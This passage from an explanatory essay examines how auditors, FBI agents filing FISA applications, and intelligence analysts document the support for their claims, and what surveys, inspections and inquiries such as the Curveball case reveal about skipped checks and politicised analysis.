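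The experiments tested how people mark the reasoning in a finished report, so they give little evidence about whether a reviewer would open an endnote and notice that the source doesn't support the sentence.

### Signing for checks that nobody made

An audit reviewer also can't tell from a tick mark or initials alone whether anyone did the check. In what auditors call ghost ticking, someone adds tick marks for checks they never made. This is a form of premature sign-off and is harder to detect than a missing document.

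Suppose R.O. has to compare eighty customer balances with Corrie's ledger. She compares fifty, runs out of time and writes L beside all eighty. If one of the other thirty balances is wrong, a reviewer who repeats ten of those thirty comparisons has a one in three chance of finding it. If all thirty are right, repeating the comparisons won't reveal that she skipped them. Even if the reviewer found an error, it would look more like a mistake than a lie. Researchers therefore mostly have to ask auditors how often they mark work as done when they haven't done it.

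Researchers have asked most often about time budgets, the number of hours a firm allows for each piece of work. A firm that bids low to win a client may allow too few hours, and staff who exceed them can look slow. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* (2021) reviews several decades of this research, most of which links tight budgets to worse work.

Auditors seem to be selective about the shortcuts they take. Margheim and Pany (1986) found that auditors were more likely to sign off early on steps they considered unimportant, and that this was more common outside the eight largest firms of the time. Coram and colleagues (2004) found that auditors under time pressure were more willing to accept doubtful evidence, and that they tended to reduce sample sizes when they thought the risk of error was low.

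This can do harm because auditors don't always know which steps matter, and they do many routine tests to find errors that nobody expects. R.O. might reasonably think that comparing balances with the ledger is dull and never finds an error, and be right for six years before a clerk at Corrie starts recording customers who don't exist.

Researchers disagree about how much time budgets lead auditors to cut quality or hide hours. Otley and Pierce (1996) found that audit seniors, who run the day-to-day work, would meet their budgets far less often if they did neither. Pierce and Sweeney (2004) thought budgets mattered less than earlier studies had reported, because a well-staffed team can cope with a tight budget. Paino and colleagues (2019) put more weight on how partners and managers lead and how the firm reviews work. Ponemon (1992) found that peer pressure had the largest effect on whether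 auditors hid their hours.

Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) found that premature sign-off increased as budgets got tighter, but fell when budgets were very tight. Perhaps auditors stop pretending to meet a budget that everyone knows is impossible. If so, premature sign-off is most likely when a team can just meet its budget by skipping a few steps.

### What auditors at the largest firms report

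The 2021 paper also reports its own survey at the UK offices of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. The researchers sent 167 questionnaires and got 145 usable replies, from trainees up to partners. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale.

Participants agreed that auditors shouldn't under-report the hours they work for a client, but also that both junior and senior staff knowingly do it when budgets are tight. Staff mostly recorded the extra hours as time that the firm doesn't charge to anyone, or worked them in their own evenings and weekends, rather than moving them to another client's bill. The researchers found no significant sign that auditors followed the form of the audit method while ignoring its substance.

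Working unpaid is better for investors than skipping checks, but it hides that the budget was too small. If R.O. needs 60 hours to test receivables and records 45, her manager will probably allow 45 again next year. Whoever takes over from her may be less willing to work unpaid, and may use ghost ticks to stay within the budget.

Experienced auditors tended to blame juniors for bad practice, and thought teams met deadlines ethically when managers and seniors coordinated with each other. Juniors disagreed, possibly because they had little say in setting the budgets. A survey of partners alone could therefore mislead readers about where the problem starts. Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007) found unethical practices more common among lower-level staff, but those staff also do most of the detailed testing, so they have more opportunities to tick off tests they haven't done.

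A five-point scale measures respondents' opinions. Even if they all strongly agreed that auditors sometimes sign off early, their answers would not show how many steps in an average audit file were falsely signed off.

Respondents probably understate their misconduct in any such survey, and the Big Four survey may be especially prone to this because a trainee filling in a form at work may worry about who will see it. The firms cooperated with the survey, and the researchers used the firms' training seminars to arrange office visits. This helps to explain the high response rate of 87 per cent, which makes it unlikely that only people with a grievance replied.

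Surveys can overstate misconduct too. If a question asks whether colleagues sign off on steps before finishing them, ten juniors who have heard about the same incident may all say yes. Respondents also differ on what counts as early sign-off. One auditor might include a colleague who initialled a step before lunch and finished it that afternoon, while another would count only a step that nobody ever did.

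Staff turnover is another source of pressure. CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024) reports that the PCAOB studied staffing at six US firms and found the lowest rates of deficient audits at those with the highest share of respondents who had started their careers there. People who know a client and the firm's methods may need fewer hours to do the same work properly. But with only six firms, the pattern could easily have another cause, such as better management that both keeps staff and produces better audits.

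### What intelligence staff think of the standards

Intelligence officials seem to have accepted the standards that followed the 2004 reform law. Marcoci and colleagues report that John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, interviewed officials and found that they generally viewed Directive 203 and ODNI's work on standards positively. The finding is more credible because Gentry is one of the directive's strongest critics. He noticed that younger analysts were more enthusiastic, perhaps because they benefited more from clear rules or had never worked without them.

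Cardillo (2010), then a senior official at the same agency, wrote that Directives 203 and 206 together forced analysts to "show their work". He admitted that his staff had struggled to apply the standards while keeping their reports readable. But he was promoting the reforms, and neither his view nor the interviews can show whether sources supported more of the sentences in reports after 2007 than before.

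### Pressure on analysts' conclusions

Analysts have less reason than auditors to pretend they did a routine check. Surveys of analysts are mostly about whether other people distorted or suppressed their work.

In its 2022 survey, ODNI asked analysts, their managers and support staff across the intelligence agencies whether they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year, in violation of Directive 203. Eighteen per cent said yes. Of those, 26 per cent had experienced it only once or twice, but 36 per cent said it happened at least monthly. About two-thirds had sought help. Of all respondents, 87 per cent felt able to uphold the directive's principles, although 37 per cent didn't know what their own agency's ombudsman did.

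More detailed results are available for one agency, the Office of Naval Intelligence, where 12 of the 113 people who answered the main question in 2022 reported distortion or suppression. When asked which standard their worst experience had mainly violated, five chose independence from politics and none chose the tradecraft standards, which include the rules on describing sources. Three said somebody had dictated the conclusion in advance, two said somebody had discouraged work on a topic without good reason, and two said somebody had delayed, shelved or recalled their analysis.

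Twelve people are too few to generalise from, but their answers point to a weakness in endnotes. Officials can use endnotes to check the sources of a report they read, but not to learn of a report that a manager told an analyst not to write. Gentry called a similar problem "politicization by omission", according to The Intercept (2024). He said that during the Obama years, analysts left issues out of regular updates because the results might displease their superiors.

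Some of the reported suppression may have been good reviewing. In the 2019 survey at Naval Intelligence, 21 people said that somebody had distorted or suppressed their analysis, or that they suspected it. Four said they were told that their argument was flawed or unconvincing, and two that their sources weren't reliable, complete or persuasive enough. Those reviewers may have been making excuses or may have caught weak support, and the analysts whose reports they rejected are not the best judges of which.

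The figures are also hard to compare over time. ODNI's summary of the Naval Intelligence surveys shows that the question changed in 2018, 2019 and 2021. Early versions were about attempts to distort analysis "in the face of persuasive evidence", while the 2022 version was about violations of Directive 203. The share answering yes rose from 6 per cent in 2010 to 14 per cent in 2018, and from 6 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent in 2022. Only six people said yes in 2021 and twelve in 2022. About one in eight of the agency's 1,007 eligible staff took part in 2022. ODNI gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which would be appropriate for a random sample, but people who choose to answer a survey about distortion may differ from those who ignore it.

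Results can also vary greatly from one workplace to another. The Intercept reports that in a 2015 survey at US Central Command, which is responsible for military operations in the Middle East, more than 65 per cent of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. This figure covers much more than political pressure, because the reasons also included editorial disagreement and conflict with an existing line of analysis.

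Zulauf (2021), who had just spent three years as the intelligence agencies' ombudsman for analytic objectivity, wrote in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that surveys and evaluations showed politicisation to be rare. But he also spoke to analysts who had complained about the handling of reports on foreign interference in the 2020 election. All of them had asked their managers for help first, and almost all told him they were not satisfied with the response. They took a risk by going to an ombudsman, since managers control assignments, travel and performance reviews.

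### The 2026 survey at the CIA

The law requires the CIA's ombudsman to survey the agency's staff on analytic objectivity every year, according to Congress.wiki's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*. The CIA hasn't published the latest results, but Shane Harris reported on them in *The Atlantic* in July 2026, based on descriptions from several people familiar with them. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes the main passages. Harris wrote that the number of employees concerned about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and that some felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions.

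According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), respondents were particularly unhappy that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had revoked the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials. They also mentioned a political climate in which the president had misrepresented intelligence to the public and told his advisers to look for evidence that the 2020 election was stolen.

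This is useful evidence that some analysts feel under pressure, but it doesn't reliably show how many. Harris's sources gave no percentages, and it isn't clear how many of the thousands of eligible employees answered the voluntary survey. If the number expressing concern rose from 60 one year to 120 the next, but total replies also doubled, the share would be unchanged. The survey could also understate how many feel pressured, since the most frightened employees may not trust an official survey enough to answer it.

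Other reports make the concern plausible. Gabbard dismissed two senior analysts in May 2025 over an assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, according to a Lawfare commentary that is strongly critical of the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* reports that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics. Himes was not a neutral source, since his party was preparing investigations of the administration at the time.

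If analysts expect to lose their jobs over an unwelcome conclusion, the deterrence condition works against honesty. They then have a reason to avoid well-supported statements as well as unsupported ones, and clear endnotes do little to protect them if the objection is to the conclusion.

The CIA's leadership thinks the bias came from the other direction. After an internal review led by the deputy director, it retracted a number of older reports because it said they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. The CIA released redacted versions of three of them, from 2015, 2020 and 2021. One was about the effect of contraceptive shortages on economic development.

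Zulauf's inquiry found both pressure from leaders and bias among analysts. He concluded that ODNI leaders had misrepresented analysts' work on election interference. He also found that some analysts seemed reluctant to put forward their work on China because they disagreed with the policies it might support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*. He interviewed analysts and leaders, read the published assessments and compared officials' public statements with the written record, which an anonymous questionnaire could not have done.

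## What inspectors found when they opened the files

Inspectors can open a file and see whether the evidence is there, so they can find skipped checks that people don't admit to in surveys. The Justice Department has done this with the FBI's applications for secret surveillance, and the PCAOB does it every year with company audits. ODNI's graders also review finished work, but they mainly grade the intelligence report itself rather than the evidence behind it.

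### A document for every fact

Before the FBI can tap the phone or search the home of someone it suspects of working for a foreign power, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires it to show a special court that it has probable cause for the suspicion. For a US person, broadly a citizen or permanent resident, the court can approve up to 90 days at a time. Only the government appears before the judge. The target doesn't know about the application and will probably never get to dispute it, so the judge has to rely on the FBI's account of the facts.

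In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which require an agent to keep a Woods File containing a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. Directive 206 requires an endnote only when a statement depends on a source, so the FBI's rule is stricter and closer to GAO's practice of indexing each sentence.

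The main steps come from the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), which audits the department from within.

1. The agent on the case sets out the facts, and a Justice Department lawyer drafts the application.
2. The agent collects a document for each fact, along with the results of certain database searches, such as whether the target has ever been an FBI informant.
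3. If the application uses an informant, the agent who handles that informant, or another authorised person, must confirm what it tells the court about the informant's reliability.
4. The agent signs a form.
5. The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form.
6. A manager at headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can check, and the application goes to the court.

The agent certifies "the accuracy of each and every factual assertion" and that the file contains backup for each one. The supervisor certifies having reviewed the file and found a document supporting every assertion. Neither certifies that the application includes everything the judge should know.

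### What the Inspector General found

In December 2019 the Inspector General reported serious errors in four applications to surveil one American. His auditors then examined whether those four were unusual. They visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted over five years. Because they chose the 29 by judgment instead of at random, the results can't give a precise error rate for all applications.

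DOJ OIG's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) reported the first results. The FBI couldn't find the original Woods File for 4 of the 29 applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. In all the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or didn't clearly support. They found an average of about 20 problems per application, and about 65 in the worst one.

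About half of the applications used information from informants, and many of those files also lacked the required confirmation that the informant was reliable. Without that confirmation, an application can overstate an informant's record, as one of the four earlier applications did with Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI was using. The agent who handled Steele later said he wouldn't have approved the description if anyone had shown it to him.

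The FBI's lawyers then went through all 29 applications and looked for support anywhere in the FBI's records. The Justice Department reported the resulting errors to the court:

| Problems in the 29 applications | Number |
|---|---|
| **Errors reported to the court** | **209** |
| Errors the Department considered material | 4 |
| Statement differed from its source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
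| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Information attributed to the wrong source | 15 |
| **Further statements with inadequate support in the Woods File, but support elsewhere** | **209** |

The two totals of 209 count different problems, so there were 418 in all, or about 14 per application.

The Department told the court that two of the 29 applications contained no inaccurate statements. But one of them had no Woods File, and the other had an incomplete one. An agent who knows a case well can evidently write an accurate application without keeping the file properly. The file matters more to a supervisor or inspector, who can't tell an accurate application from a careless one without it.

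### How many files were missing

In March 2020 the FBI's general counsel ordered every field office to account for its Woods Files back to January 2015. More than 7,000 applications fell within that period. The auditors reviewed the offices' replies and counted at least 179 files missing in whole or in part. They had already found four originals missing in their own sample, which brought the total to 183, or about 2.6 per cent.

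Four of the 29 files in the sample, or 14 per cent, were missing. If 2.6 per cent of files had been missing everywhere and the auditors had drawn their 29 at random, they would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding four or more missing. The eight offices may have been worse than most. But the wider count relied on field offices reporting on themselves, in hundreds of documents with no common format. DOJ OIG treats its figure of 179 as a minimum, and the true figure could be a good deal higher.

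The FBI had no firm rule on where to keep a Woods File or for how long. Some offices thought they had lost files when an agent transferred, and others had probably destroyed them after closing the case. Some agents also "cannibalised" files by keeping one file for an application and all its renewals, and removing documents no longer needed for the latest version. This could leave statements in earlier applications without their supporting documents. The PCAOB prevents this in audits by banning the deletion of anything from a closed audit file.

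Field offices had to rebuild the missing files. A rebuilt file can show that a statement has support, but not that anyone looked at that support before signing the form.

### Why two signatures weren't enough

Supervisors were supposed to find these gaps before the applications went to court. The Woods Files generally contained no evidence of how thoroughly supervisors had reviewed them. DOJ OIG blamed the problems mainly on too little emphasis on both that review and later oversight.

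Agents had to verify every old fact again each time they applied for a 90-day renewal. Some told the auditors that they verified only the new facts, because they had checked the old ones for the first application. In one case, errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department also reviewed a few applications after the court had approved them. Over five years, they reviewed 42 applications from the eight offices, or roughly 6 per cent, and found about 390 problems in 39 of them. The FBI therefore had plenty of warning before the Inspector General's review.

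The reviews gave agents little reason to keep better files. Offices learned in advance which applications the lawyers would examine, and could collect the documents then. An agent with an empty Woods File could therefore pass if the evidence existed somewhere else. FBI headquarters tracked its own lawyers' reports only to check that they did the reviews, not to assess the people responsible for the applications. In the deterrence condition, p was close to zero for a badly kept file, and L was small even when a reviewer found an error.

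The Justice Department has since told the court that it will no longer give advance notice of its regular reviews. Since July 2021, the agent on the case has usually sworn to the facts in court filings. Before that, a headquarters manager did so, usually without detailed knowledge of the case. An agent who swears to a statement has more to lose if it is false.

### What four material errors mean

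The four material errors occurred in three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten. This is a more useful measure than their share of all 209 errors, about 2 per cent, which depends partly on how many trivial errors the reviewers counted. One of the 209 was a quotation that gave "will be ready" where the source had "I'll be ready". If the agents had made another 200 slips like that, the share of material errors would have fallen by half, but the applications would have been no better.

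An error is material if it could influence the court's decision on probable cause. The Justice Department judged the materiality of errors in applications that its own lawyers had drafted, and it concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's decisions. The Inspector General's auditors did not judge materiality themselves.

A serious mistake can also count as immaterial if the rest of the application is strong enough. The FBI told the court that one target had returned from the country whose spying the FBI was worried about, but according to the document in the file, the trip was to a different continent. The Department considered this error immaterial. It may have been right that the other evidence was sufficient, but an independent reader might have disagreed.

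Still, the low share shows that the applications were careless far more often than they were baseless. Most of the errors were small departures from a real document, and there were only 17 statements for which the FBI found no support.

The four material errors were these:

- The FBI reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but not that the target had apparently done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.
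- It described a target as supporting a particular group, when the evidence showed support for a cause.
- It gave a date on which a target was using a financial account, although some of the evidence was several years older.
- It left out the required statement on the reliability of one of two informants.

At least two of these are omissions. The auditors weren't looking for omissions, so they could easily have missed others.

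### How a full file can still mislead

The Woods Procedures test whether each statement has support. They don't test completeness.

Suppose an agent writes that a target sent $9,000 to a company owned by a foreign intelligence officer's brother, and puts the bank record in the Woods File. A lease elsewhere in the FBI's records shows that the $9,000 was six months' rent on a flat the target rented from the company. The statement is true and the bank record supports it, so the agent and the supervisor can sign honestly. The judge will see a suspicious payment, and an auditor who compares the application with the Woods File will find nothing wrong.

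The agent has no reason to put the lease in the file, because it doesn't support any statement in the application. Under the PCAOB's documentation rule, an auditor who found comparable evidence on a significant matter would have to keep and explain it.

In May 2020 the Justice Department's lawyers began reviewing a sample of applications for material facts that agents had left out. They told the auditors that the reviews were already useful but took a lot of time. A reviewer can't follow a link to an omitted fact and has to read through the case records to find it.

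### How inspectors judge a company audit

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. It selects audits largely by risk and adds some at random, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Inspectors concentrate on certain parts of an audit, most often revenue.

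The most widely quoted result is the rate of "Part I.A" deficiencies, named after a part of the inspection report. An audit counts towards this rate if inspectors conclude that the firm didn't have enough suitable evidence for its opinion when it issued it. The opinion can cover the accounts, the company's internal controls over financial reporting, or both.

Suppose inspectors look at Corrie's $130,000 allowance for bad debts and find that the auditors relied on a company list of overdue bills without testing its accuracy. That could be a deficiency even if the allowance later proves exactly right. If inspectors looked only at revenue, they could find no deficiency in the same audit.

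These are the rates for the six largest firms, by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined Big Four rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms generally do worse. The rate for all inspected firms was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

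None of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors seek out risky ones. They also cover too many kinds of client and parts of an audit to rank firms precisely. Comparing a single part of the audit helps a little. In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 8 of the 185 Big Four audits in which they examined revenue (4 per cent), and in 8 of the 42 by BDO and Grant Thornton (19 per cent). Those two firms did worse even on the same part of the audit, though their clients may have been harder to audit.

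At both BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common problems were in how auditors tested estimates and the data or reports they used as evidence. Corrie's allowance involves both. Inspectors seem to find the most fault where an auditor has to judge whether someone else's estimate is reasonable.

Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. PCAOB staff found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

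### Whether the improvement is real

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the Big Four's fall from 20 per cent to 8 in one year. It argues that the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, and calculates only a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explained the whole fall. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, which they mostly weren't. If inspectors chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any improvement in the firms' work.

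The blog post's greater concern is that somebody may have removed findings. A firm gets 30 days to dispute a draft inspection report, and the PCAOB's board can then change it. The firm can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version before publication. In 2025 all four reports had the same date. In 2026 two were dated May, PwC's June and EY's late July, which might mean that some firms were contesting their findings. The post describes this as speculation. By law the process is confidential, so the public can't compare the drafts with the published reports.

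EY gave Ho and Flook a simpler explanation, that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Other evidence also suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. Rates had already fallen in 2024, before most of the board changed. In 2025, Thomson Reuters reported, the PCAOB's acting chair said that preliminary findings for that year showed further improvement. The new members didn't start arriving until February 2026. Deloitte alone had a rate of 4 per cent in 2020, but the Big Four's combined rate of 8 per cent is their lowest from 2020 to 2025.

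The firms have probably improved, but it isn't clear by how much. The PCAOB allows firms to discuss confidential findings with a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee its auditor. A committee could therefore learn more by asking which findings in the draft report were missing from the final one.

Even an accurate rate measures only part of a firm's work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) warns against treating inspection findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit industry and has an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is sound. Inspectors also depend on the file being genuine, and some firms have altered files or cheated inspectors in other ways.

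### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the board's five members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

The SEC approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 per cent (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The budget also reduced staff numbers and roughly halved board members' pay (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*). In November 2026 the board approved $350 million for 2027, pending SEC clearance (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board also adopted a plan to overhaul inspections so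 that they find faults faster.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. A firm probably knows better than anyone which of its audits are weak. But using its assessments would give it some influence over which files inspectors open, and it could try to hide a bad audit by rating it low risk. The PCAOB could reduce that danger by continuing to pick some audits at random.

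The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If the board drops it, inspections will become more important as an outside check on those firms.

### Grading intelligence reports

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group grades finished intelligence. According to Riehle, it draws a random sample of the agencies' reports every year. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on every tradecraft standard except accuracy, then agree on a score. A third person reviews the result, and the group sends Congress a summary.

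Because the sample is random, if 30 per cent of the sampled reports described their sources poorly, roughly 30 per cent of all the reports in the pool probably did too. Neither the 29 FBI applications nor the PCAOB's inspections allow an estimate like that. But ODNI's scores don't seem to be public. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that ODNI's reports and his agency's own grades showed steady improvement. He was responsible for the work he was praising, and outsiders can't check his claim without the numbers.

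His agency's grading board has worked in much the same way since about 2008. Each pair of graders comes from a different division than the one that wrote the report, and they must explain every score in writing. Outside graders are less likely to go easy on a colleague, but they may not know the subject. A grader who has never worked on Karsia might give the Tolm report a 3 for its sourcing without realising that any specialist would have checked the local newspaper.

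Leaving out accuracy makes the grades easier to assign but less informative. According to Riehle, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee tried to grade accuracy in 1951 by reviewing 36 of its past assessments of communist intentions. It judged that events had proved 25 correct and 3 incorrect, all 3 of them about China, while the other 8 were "not yet proved incorrect".

A success rate of 25 out of 36 is less impressive than it looks. The reviewers acknowledged that they had worded some judgments vaguely enough to allow a wide margin of error. The committee had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade in 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. A review of written forecasts can easily miss such failures because there may be no forecast to check.

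Modern graders would face the same difficulties. They would have to wait until the end of 2027 to score the forecast about submarines at Tolm, and if the analyst had given no date, they might never be able to score it. But without accuracy scores, ODNI can't show that better-sourced reports contain more accurate forecasts.

### Whether the graders survived the cuts

ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. By July 2026 it had little more than half that number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The cuts were especially deep at the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments.

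The grading group probably still exists in some form. It wasn't among the units ODNI said it was closing or shrinking in August 2025. Under Directive 203, the group's chief is also ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, and that post appeared on an ODNI organisation chart (2025). Curlee and Feinberg (2026), harsh critics of ODNI's leadership, still wrote of the ombudsman in the present tense in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* in July 2026. They argued that the post offers little protection because its holder answers to the same leaders who might pressure analysts. None of this directly confirms that the grading continues.

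Political leaders can also apply the standards themselves. When ODNI announced in August 2025 that it was closing its long-range forecasting group, it said the director's team had found that a draft of the group's main report violated tradecraft standards. The team might have been right, but the announcement included no scores or examples from the draft. Outsiders would have had some basis for judging the accusation if ODNI had released a grade from two independent graders, with their written reasons.

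If the group survives, it may have far fewer people. Many of ODNI's staff are on loan from other agencies, and most of those who left in the summer of 2026 returned to those agencies. With only a few graders, the group could still draw a random sample and send Congress its yearly report, but the sample might be too small to show whether sourcing was getting better or worse.

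## Investigations of failed sourcing and altered audit files

Inspectors and graders mostly look at routine work, while official inquiries follow serious failures and can question the people involved.

### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

In an October 2002 estimate, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, sets out this and the estimate's other judgments. Searches after the invasion found neither the weapons nor the facilities. The commission wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

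The story of the mobile facilities came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer living in Germany, codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on laboratories built into lorries. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out nearly a hundred reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001.

The commission found that the estimate did not make clear enough how heavily its biological judgments depended on this one man, or how many problems he had as a source. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, gave the public an even more confident version. He told the UN Security Council about an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile facilities, and mentioned three other sources who supported the eyewitness's account. Both major official inquiries traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly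 to Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

One of the other three sources was an Iraqi defector whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The October estimate still included his information, and Powell used it four months later. Nobody had connected the warning to the reports already in circulation. An auditor who withdrew a bad document could follow the upward codes to every sheet that relied on it, but the intelligence agencies had nothing similar.

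### Where the doubts stopped

Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war:

- In May 2000 a US defence official on loan to the CIA met him. He seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In April 2002 another allied intelligence service told the CIA that it wasn't convinced he was wholly reliable, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
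- In the autumn of 2002 a German officer warned the head of a CIA division that he might be a fabricator.
- The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met him in 2000 raised concerns again. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

The DIA's collectors passed the reports on without trying to validate the source, which the commission called a major failure. The commission also found that the analysts' resistance to contrary information suggested they were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported their assumptions. OnTheIssues, a website that collects government reports, reproduces both findings. The CIA division chief said he had passed the German warning to his superiors, but the director and deputy director at the time said they did not receive it.

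Curveball's reports did describe mobile laboratories, so anyone who opened one would have found much of what the estimate cited it for. The estimate failed mainly on reliability, because no US officer had questioned Curveball properly. It also failed on completeness, because readers didn't learn of the doubts about him, and in places on support. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*).

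The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports the commission's finding that Curveball also affected assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. Endnotes could not have shown the full extent of this influence, because an analyst who already believes that Iraq has a large biological programme may find thin evidence of a chemical one more convincing without citing Curveball.

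ODNI's later rules would have fixed only part of this. Readers could have learned from a source summary statement that a major judgment depended on one man whom US officers hadn't questioned, but they might still not have learned of any doubts the collectors left out of their reports. The process lacked someone outside the group that relied on Curveball who had the authority to question him, or to withdraw his reports until somebody did.

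### How much the policymakers were to blame

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies intelligence failures, and John Gentry, a former CIA analyst and critic of Directive 203, think policymakers were the larger cause of what went wrong over Iraq. Senior officials were publicly arguing for confronting Iraq before the estimate existed, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks after senators asked for one. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary, so better endnotes would have made little difference to the others.

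The early inquiries had limited ability to test this view. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used intelligence, and the Senate committee left most of that question for a later phase. According to Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee finished in 2008 and concluded that several specific claims by the administration about Iraq's weapons went beyond the intelligence available at the time. But it also found that the administration's statements about biological weapons and mobile laboratories matched what the agencies had reported.

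Betts and Gentry may well be right about why the United States went to war, but the evidence suggests that the agencies were responsible for officials' belief in the mobile laboratories. Although officials had a reason to welcome Curveball's story, analysts had presented it to them with far too much confidence.

### The dispute over the 2017 assessment

By 2016 the directives on sourcing had been in force for nine years. That December, President Obama ordered an assessment of Russia's interference in the presidential election, which the agencies issued in secret and public versions in January 2017. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this last judgment, and the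 NSA moderate confidence.

The argument since then has mostly been about the word "aspired". That judgment rested mainly on one highly classified report, according to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, had ordered. Analysts inferred the rest from the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and from the logic that hurting one candidate in a two-person race helps the other.

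The disputed text concerns Putin's decision to leak Democratic Party emails. The Washington Examiner's *Declassified documents appear to contradict several statements former CIA Director John Brennan* quotes it. Putin made the decision, it says, after coming to believe that the Democratic nominee had better odds of winning. It adds that Trump, "whose victory Putin was counting on", probably couldn't win convincingly. A senior CIA officer said that five people had read the clause in five ways. Three readings matter most:

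- Putin hoped Trump would win. This is the reading the assessment needed.
- Putin expected Trump to win. This fits badly with the rest of the sentence, in which Clinton has the better odds.
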